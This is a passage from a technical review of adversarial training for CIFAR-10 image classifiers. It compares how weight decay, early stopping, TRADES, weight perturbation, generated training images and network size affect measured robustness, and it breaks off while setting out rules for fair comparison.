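| Weight decay | 0.0001 (4), 0.0002 (9), 0.0005 (8) |
| Batch size | 128 (11), 256 (5), other values from 32 to 200 (5) |
| Learning rate | 0.1 at the start (14), other values or schedules reaching up to 0.3 (7) |
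| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | Yes (2), no (19) |
| Gradual increase of the perturbation limit at the start | Yes (2), no (19) |

Pang and colleagues suspect that 0.0002 became common because Mądry and colleagues had used it. The difference in weight decay also affects the AutoAttack ranking of nine CIFAR-10 networks, which the early-stopped baseline led. The survey lists a weight decay of 0.0002 for the methods behind six of the other eight networks, including TRADES, local linearisation and feature scattering. Only YOPO shared the baseline's 0.0005, and ME-Net is not in the survey. The baseline therefore had another advantage over most of its competitors, in addition to its checkpoint and its wider network.

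Inconsistent settings are still a problem. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) describe a "crisis of comparability" among methods that speed up adversarial training. They retrained more than twenty with the same weight decay (0.0005), batch size (128) and learning rate schedule, and chose every checkpoint using validation images. Even then, the comparison with plain PGD training depends on weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, PGD reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. The leading one-step methods reached about 50% in less than half the training time, which is more than five points above PGD without averaging and slightly below PGD with it. The fair comparison is to PGD with averaging, since Pan and Yao say they used weight averaging for all methods.

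### What weight decay does

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each update. In its simplest form, with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla_w L + \lambda w\big)$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss and the second pulls the weight towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each update removes 0.005% of the weight. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 390 updates at a batch size of 128, so a weight that received no gradient would shrink by about 2% per epoch. With a weight decay of 0.0002, it would shrink by about 0.8%. Most of these runs also use momentum, which speeds up the shrinkage at both values. A network can therefore keep large weights only if the gradients from the training images keep enlarging them, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual images.

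Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-34-20 with plain PGD at the three common weight decay values and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy from each run.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
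| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

For the WRN-34-10, PGD-10 accuracy varies by 7.2 points as weight decay changes, while clean accuracy varies by only 0.3. Tuning weight decay on clean images would therefore have given almost no reason to prefer one value over another. Rice and colleagues would not have noticed how much values below 0.0005 hurt, because that was the smallest value in their weight decay experiment.

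All these figures come from early-stopped networks, so early stopping doesn't make up for a low weight decay. Networks with less weight decay learn faster at first and overfit sooner, so the low-decay networks might have passed their peak before the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. To check, Pang and colleagues moved the learning rate cuts for the two smaller values to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the 0.0005 run, but robust accuracy was still lower. In plots, the decision boundaries lay farther from the images at 0.0005, which may explain the difference.

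Gowal and colleagues also found that a weight decay of 0.0005 works best, but in their experiments smaller values did much less harm. They trained a WRN-28-10 and tested it with an attack about as strong as AutoAttack.

| Weight decay | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 45.74% |
| 0.00005 | | 49.34% |
| 0.0001 | 46.43% | 50.72% |
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | |
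| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 50.80% |
| 0.001 | | 50.44% |
| 0.005 | | 47.61% |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 gained 5.8 points in one set of experiments and 0.1 in the other. The networks, schedules and code all differ, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. The 5.8-point gain comes from a training setup close to Rice and colleagues' and may not hold in others.

The best weight decay also depends on the dataset. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) searched for the best value using plain PGD training, with checkpoints chosen on held-out images, and settled on 0.00089 for CIFAR-10, 0.0005 for CIFAR-100 and 0.0000005 for SVHN. On CIFAR-10, smaller values led to robust overfitting, while larger ones prevented it but kept the network from fitting its training images well.

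They then proposed adjusting weight decay at every update, so that its pull on the weights towards zero stays in fixed proportion to the gradient of the loss. This raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.19% with the best fixed value to 50.03%. But the starting point was low, and the networks used a cosine learning rate schedule. When Gowal and colleagues switched the same architecture from stepwise cuts to a cosine schedule, its robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. Ordinary weight decay with stepwise cuts thus did about as well as the adaptive method with a cosine schedule, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different training attacks and validation sets. Much of the 4.8-point gain may come from compensating for a poor combination of settings.

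### Batch size and the smaller settings

Batch size can matter almost as much as weight decay if the learning rate stays the same. In Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 runs, PGD-10 accuracy was 56.60% with batches of 128 images but only 50.17% with batches of 512. Multiplying the learning rate by four to match the larger batches, a common rule, raised accuracy to 55.49%.

Weight decay may partly explain why larger batches lowered accuracy. With batches four times as large, an epoch has a quarter as many updates, so weight decay shrinks the weights a quarter as much. In that respect the run resembles one with a weight decay of about 0.000125, and its accuracy falls between those of the 0.0001 and 0.0002 runs. Raising the learning rate restores the lost shrinkage. But weight decay can't fully explain the effect of batch size, because batches of 64 also lowered accuracy by about two points, with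 or without an adjusted learning rate. A batch size of 128 isn't always best, either. Gowal and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 51.68%, with batches of 512, compared with 50.80% with 128.

The table shows how other changes affected Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, which had 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with the default settings.

| Change from the default | Clean accuracy, points | AutoAttack, points |
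|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0002 instead of 0.0005 | +0.1 | −3.5 |
| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | −5.1 | −5.7 |
| Training attack ends soon after it succeeds | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Batch normalisation in eval mode during the attack | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Softplus activation instead of ReLU | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Learning rate rises from zero over the first 10 epochs | +0.3 | −0.2 |

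Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. In train mode it computes these from the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. PGD-10 passes each batch through the network ten times, and in train mode every pass also changes the running averages that the finished network will use on test images. Zhang and colleagues used eval mode for TRADES, while Rice and colleagues used train mode. Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.3 points either way, so this difference can't explain the baseline's lead in robustness.

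Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class, for example from 1 to 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other classes. It can also obstruct gradient-based attacks, so Pang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with 1,000-step PGD and with an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. A gain of 0.2 to 0.6 points remained at the strongest attack settings. Gowal and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In their tests, a smoothing of 0.2 raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points, but 0.1 lowered it by the same amount.

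The activation function determines how each unit in the network responds to its input. ReLU, the usual choice, has a sharp corner at zero, which softplus rounds off. Pang and colleagues found that softplus added 1.4 points under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. Gowal and colleagues found that softplus was slightly worse than ReLU, while Swish, another smooth function, was 0.6 points better. These small, inconsistent effects can make it unclear which of two methods a point apart is better, but they are too small to explain a gap of several points.

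### TRADES at equal weight decay

Measuring what TRADES adds requires comparing it with plain PGD training at the same weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained both methods at both values. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, for a WRN-34-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and batch normalisation in train mode.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain in AutoAttack accuracy |
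|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72% (86.14%) | 52.19% (86.07%) | +3.5 |
| TRADES | 50.94% (84.50%) | 53.83% (84.04%) | +2.9 |
| TRADES lead | +2.2 (−1.6) | +1.6 (−2.0) | |

TRADES is more robust in both columns. But if only plain PGD training gets the higher weight decay, as in the 2020 comparison, plain PGD training leads by 52.19% to 50.94%, or about 1.3 points. Under PGD-10 its lead is 2.0 points, close to the 1.8 points by which Rice and colleagues' baseline beat their retrained TRADES network. The difference in weight decay alone is large enough to account for their result.

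The wider WRN-34-20 shows the same pattern. TRADES leads plain PGD training by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002 and by 1.0 when both use 0.0005, but it trails by 2.1 when only PGD training uses 0.0005 and TRADES stays at 0.0002. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. When Pang and colleagues trained the narrower network five times using TRADES with eval mode and a weight decay of 0.0005, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 53.94% with a standard deviation of only 0.10 points.

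Low weight decay probably hurt the published TRADES network less than the table suggests. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay, eval mode and limit of 0.031, it reached 51.85%, 1.2 points below the 53.08% of the network that Zhang and colleagues released. Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate 25 epochs later than Zhang and colleagues did, which gives a network with low weight decay more time to overfit. With the higher weight decay, TRADES averaged 54.28% over five runs, only about 1.2 points above the released network.

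TRADES loses 1.6 to 2.0 points of clean accuracy and gains a similar amount of robust accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each measure matters to the user, and on whether plain PGD training could make the same trade-off some other way.

### DeepMind's comparison with early stopping for every method

Gowal and colleagues tested that possibility while comparing training losses, using the same weight decay and validation-based early stopping for every method. They included MART, a 2020 method that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The table shows results for a WRN-28-10, with and without 500,000 additional images.

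| Method | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra data | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 58.41 ± 0.25% | 84.85% | 90.93% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 82.74% | 88.36% |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 80.51% | 90.45% |

TRADES beats plain PGD training by 1.1 points without extra data and by 1.0 points with it. MART also leads by 1.1 points without extra data, but loses that lead with it. The comparison slightly favors TRADES and MART, because their figures come from whichever of two runs did better on validation data, while those for plain PGD training are averages over ten runs. Picking the better of two runs adds only about 0.1 points.

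The choice of attack still matters after early stopping. One large MART network, trained with extra data, had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

Plain PGD training can similarly trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy if the training attack has a slightly larger perturbation limit than the test attack. With a training limit of 9.6/255, it reached 51.81% robust accuracy and 83.60% clean accuracy, almost level with TRADES. Gowal and colleagues concluded that a larger limit can close the gap and wrote that TRADES doesn't benefit in the same way. However, in their appendix, TRADES rose to 52.80% robust accuracy with a training limit of 8.8/255, which restores its lead of about one point. When extra data was available, TRADES gained nothing from a larger limit.

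Gowal and colleagues also varied the training loss separately from the attack that generates the training images. They combined the losses from plain PGD training and TRADES with each of three attacks. The first maximises the cross-entropy, as is usual in plain PGD training, the second maximises the divergence between predictions, as is usual in TRADES, and the third maximises the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one.

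| What the training attack maximises | Plain cross-entropy loss | TRADES loss | TRADES lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.80% | 52.76% | 2.0 |
| Divergence between predictions | 48.53% | 51.91% | 3.4 |
| Margin | 48.79% | 51.28% | 2.5 |

The standard versions of the two methods differ by 1.1 points, but when both use the same training attack, the TRADES loss is ahead by at least two points. TRADES does worse with its usual attack in this setting, but with extra data it does slightly better with that attack (59.45%) than with a cross-entropy attack (58.98%).

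The advantage is less reliable on other datasets. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy. The table shows average accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Plain PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.74% (82.92%) | 47.62% (79.67%) | 46.70% (77.93%) |
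| CIFAR-100 | 25.02% (56.56%) | 24.51% (55.39%) | 25.00% (49.83%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 17.07% (46.32%) | 16.60% (46.75%) | 17.18% (39.70%) |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, TRADES is 0.9 points ahead on CIFAR-10, though its clean accuracy is more than three points lower, and about half a point behind on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Under ℓ2 attacks, it trails by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but leads by 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Under equal conditions, TRADES therefore keeps a lead of one or two points on CIFAR-10 under the usual ℓ∞ attack, with no assurance of a gain elsewhere.

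### Why the 9.6-point gap has no unique breakdown

Mądry et al. and Zhang et al. both used a weight decay of 0.0002, so weight decay did not cause the original 9.6-point gap between their networks. Weight decay differed only in comparisons with the 2020 baseline. The gap cannot be divided into separate contributions from the checkpoint, weight decay and the method, because the effect of each depends on the others.

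In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, the credit each factor gets depends on which one changes first, even with just two factors. Moving from plain PGD training with weight decay of 0.0002 to TRADES with weight decay of 0.0005 raises AutoAttack accuracy by 5.1 points, from 48.72% to 53.83%. If the method changes first, the method accounts for 2.2 points and weight decay for 2.9. If weight decay changes first, weight decay accounts for 3.5 points and the method for 1.6. The method's share is therefore 43% in one order and 32% in the other, and neither order is more correct.

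The gains from smaller settings are not additive either. On the WRN-34-10, softplus alone added 0.5 points and label smoothing of 0.2 alone added 0.8, but together they added only 0.7.

Weight decay and the choice of checkpoint probably also interact, since a network with less weight decay overfits sooner and may benefit more from early stopping. The length of training matters too. When Pang and colleagues trained against the one-step attack for only 15 epochs, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gained 1.1 points, about a third of what it gained in the 110-epoch PGD runs. The estimate that early stopping explains about two thirds of the original gap comes from runs where the plain PGD network had a weight decay of 0.0005. The original gap was measured with a weight decay of 0.0002, and the share could be different at that value.

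Measuring these interactions would require training both methods at both weight decays, then testing the best and final checkpoints of all four runs, eight networks in total, under the same attack. Pang and colleagues report the four best checkpoints but not the final ones. Rice and colleagues report both, but their plain PGD results use only a weight decay of 0.0005, and their TRADES results use different code, schedules and attacks, so their figures can't supply the missing results.

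## Regularisation, extra data and weight averaging measured against early stopping

Early stopping limits robust overfitting by discarding the later part of a training run. An alternative is to try to prevent the overfitting and keep the whole run. Rice and colleagues tested five ways of doing this in 2020, and only extra training data clearly beat early stopping. Later methods have done better, and the largest gains came from generated images, longer training and bigger networks.

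### The 2020 tests

All five tests used plain PGD training of a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Two of the methods add a penalty on the network's weights to the loss. The ℓ1 penalty uses their absolute values, and the ℓ2 penalty, better known as weight decay, uses their squares. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion. The fifth method drew half of every training batch from the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues had labelled with an ordinary classifier.

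Rice and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty, of cutout and of mixup, and reported the one that worked best for each. The "best" figures in the table are the highest test score from each run, and the "final" figures average the last five epochs. For early stopping, the "final" figure comes from the checkpoint chosen on validation images.

| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, best → final |
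|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% → 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.6% → 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 85.1% → 84.3% |
| Cutout, 14-pixel squares | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% → 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% → 76.7% |
| Extra images with pseudo-labels | 59.8% | 52.9% | 82.8% → 77.0% |

No method's final checkpoint reached the 53.1% of early stopping. Combining early stopping with the penalties, cutout or mixup raised the best checkpoint's score by at most 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on 10,000 images. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting made the network fit its training images so poorly that it ended up less robust, while weaker ones left the overfitting in place.

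Extra data raised the best checkpoint's robust test accuracy by 6.5 points, but the gain depended on choosing the checkpoint carefully. On average, the final network was no better than an early-stopped one trained without the extra images. Robust test accuracy varied by almost 10 points even after training accuracy had settled, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. Rice and colleagues did not attribute this variation to robust overfitting, because the smoothed curve stayed fairly flat. Training with the extra data also took twice as much computation per epoch.

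### Two figures for the ℓ2 penalty

The 2020 preprint reports the final robust accuracy with the ℓ2 penalty as 44.8% in the main table but 48.6% in the fuller appendix table. The appendix also lists a drop of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint's 53.6%, which matches the main table's figure, whereas the appendix's own figure implies a drop of 5.0 points.

The conference version by Rice and colleagues keeps 44.8%. The main table in both versions also misprints the difference as 55.2, repeating the final error. The text calls the ℓ2 penalty the best explicit regulariser, which would be true at 48.6% but not at 44.8%, because the ℓ1 penalty finished at 47.0%. A figure caption gives the penalty strength as 0.005, but the text gives 0.05.

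The 44.8% figure seems more likely to be right, since it matches the listed fall and appears in both versions. The 48.6% figure equals the Wide ResNet's final accuracy in the main experiment, so it may be a copying error. With either figure, training to the end with the ℓ2 penalty did worse than early stopping.

### What it takes to beat early stopping

Suppose plain PGD training peaks at 53% robust accuracy and ends at 44%. A new method that reaches 53% and stays there is nine points ahead at the end of the run, but keeping the earlier checkpoint from plain PGD training gives the same 53%. A method improves on early stopping only if its best checkpoint is more robust than the baseline's, with both chosen in the same way.

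Training with Cutout ends at 51.2% robust accuracy, almost seven points above the 44.4% that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports for plain PGD training on the same kind of network, under a slightly different attack. Cutout's best checkpoint only ties with that of plain training, so Cutout can partly replace early stopping but does not raise the best robust accuracy a researcher can get from a run.

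A method that improves only the final checkpoint can still be convenient. The researcher can train on the validation images instead of attacking them after every epoch, although those checks add only about 2% to training time.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its training method, BETA-AT, outperforms other methods, including plain PGD training, at the last step of training. Plain PGD training has usually lost several points of robust accuracy by then, so this result doesn't establish that BETA-AT beats early-stopped PGD training.

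### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation passes the test on CIFAR-10. It attacks the network's weights as well as its images, so that training favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. With ρ as the average loss on attacked images, w as the weights and v as the shift, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\rho(w+v)$$

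The limit applies to each layer l separately. With γ = 0.005, the shift in a layer can be at most 0.5% of the overall size of its weights. For each batch, the method works in four steps:

1. Perturb the images with PGD, as usual.
2. Shift the weights by one gradient step that raises the loss on the whole batch.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

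The method adds about 8% to training time. The table compares it with plain PGD training on a pre-activation ResNet-18, with results averaged over five runs and measured under 20-step PGD. The last column gives the best-checkpoint results that Rice and colleagues reported under PGD-10.

| Dataset and threat model | Plain PGD, best → final | With weight perturbation, best → final | Gain at best checkpoint | Rice and colleagues, best |
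|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% → 44.44% | 55.39% → 54.73% | 2.6 | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% → 20.82% | 30.71% → 30.28% | 3.5 | 28.1% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% → 44.49% | 59.12% → 55.87% | 5.8 | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% → 65.93% | 72.69% → 72.08% | 3.5 | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% → 35.27% | 45.60% → 44.66% | 4.3 | 43.2% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% → 65.03% | 72.57% → 67.73% | 5.7 | 74.8% |

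On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, the final checkpoint gained 10.3 points and the best one gained 2.6. Early stopping alone lifts plain PGD training by 8.4 points, about four fifths of the improvement at the end of training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, attributing the method's gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting. In its experiments, small weight perturbations raised the best checkpoint somewhat, but large ones lowered it.

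The SVHN gains are the least convincing, although they look the largest. The plain PGD networks were about eight points less robust on SVHN than Rice and colleagues' 2020 networks, and even the networks trained with weight perturbation didn't match the 2020 results. The attacks differed slightly, but on CIFAR-10, where they differed in the same way, the gap was only half a point. The SVHN networks trained with weight perturbation also lost 3 to 5 points after their peak, so they still needed early stopping.

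The gain on CIFAR-10 persists under AutoAttack. With a WRN-34-10, weight perturbation raised the robust accuracy of plain PGD training from 52.60% to 54.04%. For TRADES, the paper reports a rise from 53.08% to 56.17%, but the 53.08% matches the network released in 2019, which was trained with a low weight decay. The gain shrinks to about 2.2 points when compared with the 53.94% that Pang and colleagues averaged for TRADES with a higher weight decay.

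The paper also suggests why weight perturbation improves the best checkpoint. Early stopping ends training before the network has learned all it could from the training images. Around epoch 100, a network trained with plain PGD withstood the attack on about 60% of these images, 20 percentage points less than at the end of training. Weight perturbation lets the network keep learning from them while losing less robustness on new images. The paper also repeats the 2020 tests of ℓ1, ℓ2, cutout and mixup and again finds that none beats early stopping, although its ℓ1 penalty was ten times weaker than the best one in the 2020 appendix.

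### Weight averaging, distillation and stronger augmentation

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network that follows the first one slowly. After each update, the copy's weights w̄ move a small part of the way towards the current weights w:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w$$

With τ = 0.995, the copy averages the weights over roughly the last 200 updates, which evens out the jumps from one update to the next. The researcher tests and keeps this copy.

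Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging improved robustness about as much as switching from plain PGD training to TRADES, which added 1.1 points in their experiments. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging improved plain PGD training by 6.2 points. Both gains were measured at the best checkpoint, and the gap between them suggests that the benefit depends on the rest of the training setup.

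Weight averaging doesn't remove the need for early stopping. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) combined weight averaging with TRADES and label smoothing in a 400-epoch run on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 54.37% at the best checkpoint to 45.29% at the end.

In distillation, a network learns from another network's class probabilities instead of fixed labels, so training pushes it less towards confidence on images it can't learn robustly. In self-distillation, those probabilities come from the network itself or an earlier copy. RobustBench lists self-adaptive training, which mixes a network's own past predictions into its labels, at 53.34% for a WRN-34-10. That is 1.2 points above the early-stopped plain PGD network of the same size that Pang and colleagues trained, but the self-adaptive network was tested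 with a slightly smaller perturbation limit, which probably accounts for about a third of the lead. Low-temperature distillation, which uses a separate teacher network, reaches 56.94% with the same architecture. The leaderboard tests one checkpoint per network, so it doesn't measure how much robustness these methods lose by the end of training.

Stronger augmentation gives mixed results. Wang and colleagues note that almost all attempts to prevent robust overfitting with augmentation alone had failed, while an earlier study by Rebuffi and colleagues got better results by combining augmentation with weight averaging. One augmentation strategy from 2022 scores 57.81% on the leaderboard with a WRN-34-10 and no extra images, 5.6 points above plain PGD training at that size. The score comes from a complete training recipe, so augmentation may not explain the whole gain.

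Wang and colleagues found that stronger augmentation did not improve robustness when the training set included a million generated images. They compared five stronger schemes, including cutout, with the usual random cropping and flipping. The usual scheme gave 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the others gave between 62.81% and 63.30%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.12 points, so the best of the five tied with the usual scheme and the worst did slightly worse.

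### Generated training images

The million images came from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Wang and colleagues used one trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method needs no new photographs. They generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth of each class. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so the computation per epoch stayed the same.

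They then varied the number of generated images while training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs. They selected the best epoch by PGD-40 accuracy on validation images, and the table reports accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Change after best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.1 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.9 |
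| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.8 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.2 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.0 |

The first million generated images improve the best checkpoint by 9.0 points. With 500,000 or more, early stopping makes almost no difference, because the best and final checkpoints are about as close as two runs with the same settings.

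With enough extra images, the old advice to train for as long as possible works again. Without generated images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, extending the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%, and the final checkpoint was only 0.01 points below the best.

Wang and colleagues still kept early stopping as a default, because it helps on the original dataset and does no harm on larger ones. They did not see the large swings that Rice and colleagues had seen with extra data. Weight averaging and a learning rate that falls smoothly towards the end of training are likely reasons, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

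Image quality matters as well as quantity. The classifier reached 57.78% when trained on images that the diffusion model produced in 5 steps each, compared with 63.35% for 20 steps. Using more than 20 steps brought no further gain.

### Larger networks

Bigger networks also improve the best checkpoint, but by less than extra data does. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, plain PGD training reached 50.80% with a WRN-28-10 and 52.91% with a WRN-34-20, a gain of 2.1 points with about five times as many parameters. With a combined recipe that included weight averaging and a smoother activation function, moving from a WRN-34-20 to a WRN-70-16 added only 0.3 points, from 56.86% to 57.20%.

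With extra photographs, the same recipe reached 62.80% on a WRN-28-10 and 65.88% on a WRN-70-16, a gain of about three points from the larger network. Using the larger network and the extra photographs together improved robustness much more than either did alone.

These runs still selected checkpoints on validation images. The WRN-70-16 trained without extra data reached its validation peak after about four hours.

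### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the early-stopped PGD baseline ranked 65th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the ℓ∞ threat model, with 53.42% robust accuracy. It had ranked fourth in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison. The table compares it with selected entries.

| Rank | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
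| 5 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 11 | WRN-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues | Extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 38 | WRN-34-20, data filtering | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| 39 | WRN-34-10, larger perturbation limits | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| 65 | WRN-34-20, early-stopped PGD | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |

The top 37 networks all learned from extra or generated images, either directly or through a network they build on. Of the 64 networks ahead of the baseline, only 16 used neither, and three of those lead it by less than half a point. The best of the 16 has the same architecture as the baseline and is 4.7 points more robust. Methods restricted to the original 50,000 images can therefore still clearly improve on early-stopped PGD training, but by much less than the networks at the top of the list.

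*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, counts 98 robust networks on this list, all from 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%, almost exactly the baseline's score. The ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

*VanillaBench* ranks a different network first, MeanSparse, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse modifies the network that RobustBench ranks first by suppressing small variations in its internal signals, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker. RobustBench therefore also reports its accuracy under an attack that replaces this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. That accuracy is 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second.

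### Gains from data and scale, and from the loss

These causes can't be separated using the leaderboard, because its entries differ in many ways at once. They are easier to separate in comparisons that keep the network and most other settings fixed. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength.

| Change | Setting | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
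| Add 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 54.37% → 63.35% | 9.0 |
| Train for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 63.69% → 67.31% | 3.6 |
| Use a newer diffusion model | WRN-28-10, 1 million images, 800 epochs | 60.73% → 63.96% | 3.2 |
| Replace WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 | 1 million images, 400 epochs | 63.35% → 65.54% | 2.2 |
| Add weight perturbation | WRN-34-10, plain PGD training | 52.60% → 54.04% | 1.4 |
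| Replace the plain PGD loss with TRADES | WRN-28-10, no extra images | 50.80% → 51.91% | 1.1 |
| Use a reworked TRADES penalty | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 67.31% → 67.73% | 0.4 |

Changes to data, training length and network size brought between 2 and 9 points each, while changes to the loss brought about one point or less. Weight perturbation falls between these two groups because it changes how the network trains without adding data or parameters. The gains can't be added up, and the newer diffusion model's images were also labelled differently.

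The weight of the TRADES penalty, β, also matters little once there are enough images. When Wang and colleagues varied β from 2 to 8 with a million generated images, robust accuracy stayed between 62.32% and 63.35%. It peaked at β = 5, and stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

Recent results on new losses fit this pattern. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a new loss with TRADES in Gowal and colleagues' setup, averaging three runs for each loss. It reports robust accuracy gains of 1.12 points on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-70-16 and 0.29 points on SVHN. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose, by 2.54 points.

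*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match both the correct labels and a diffusion model's internal representations. This improved adversarial training consistently across datasets and settings, beyond what generated images alone provide.

A newer method doesn't necessarily beat the 2020 baseline. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that FTA2C, a 2026 add-on to adversarial training, has less than 50% accuracy under the strongest tests with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Early-stopped plain PGD training reached 52.19% with the same architecture in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

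Some researchers now aim to recover clean accuracy instead of raising robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the training attack only on images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation could make the network misclassify them. On a ResNet-18, this hardly changed robust accuracy but could raise clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

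## How to compare robustness training methods fairly

A comparison of two training methods is fair when only the methods can explain the difference in their scores. Many of the comparisons behind the gains reported in 2019 and 2020 were unfair because checkpoints, weight decay, network size or test attacks also differed. Each of the eight rules below prevents an error that has distorted results, and the last column gives an example of how large that error can be on CIFAR-10.

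| Rule | Error it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose every method's checkpoint by the same rule | Comparing one method's peak with another's overfitted end | Plain PGD training lost 8.2 points after its peak |
| Choose it on validation images and use the test images once | Counting lucky selection as robustness | About 0.5 points for the best of ten equally good checkpoints |
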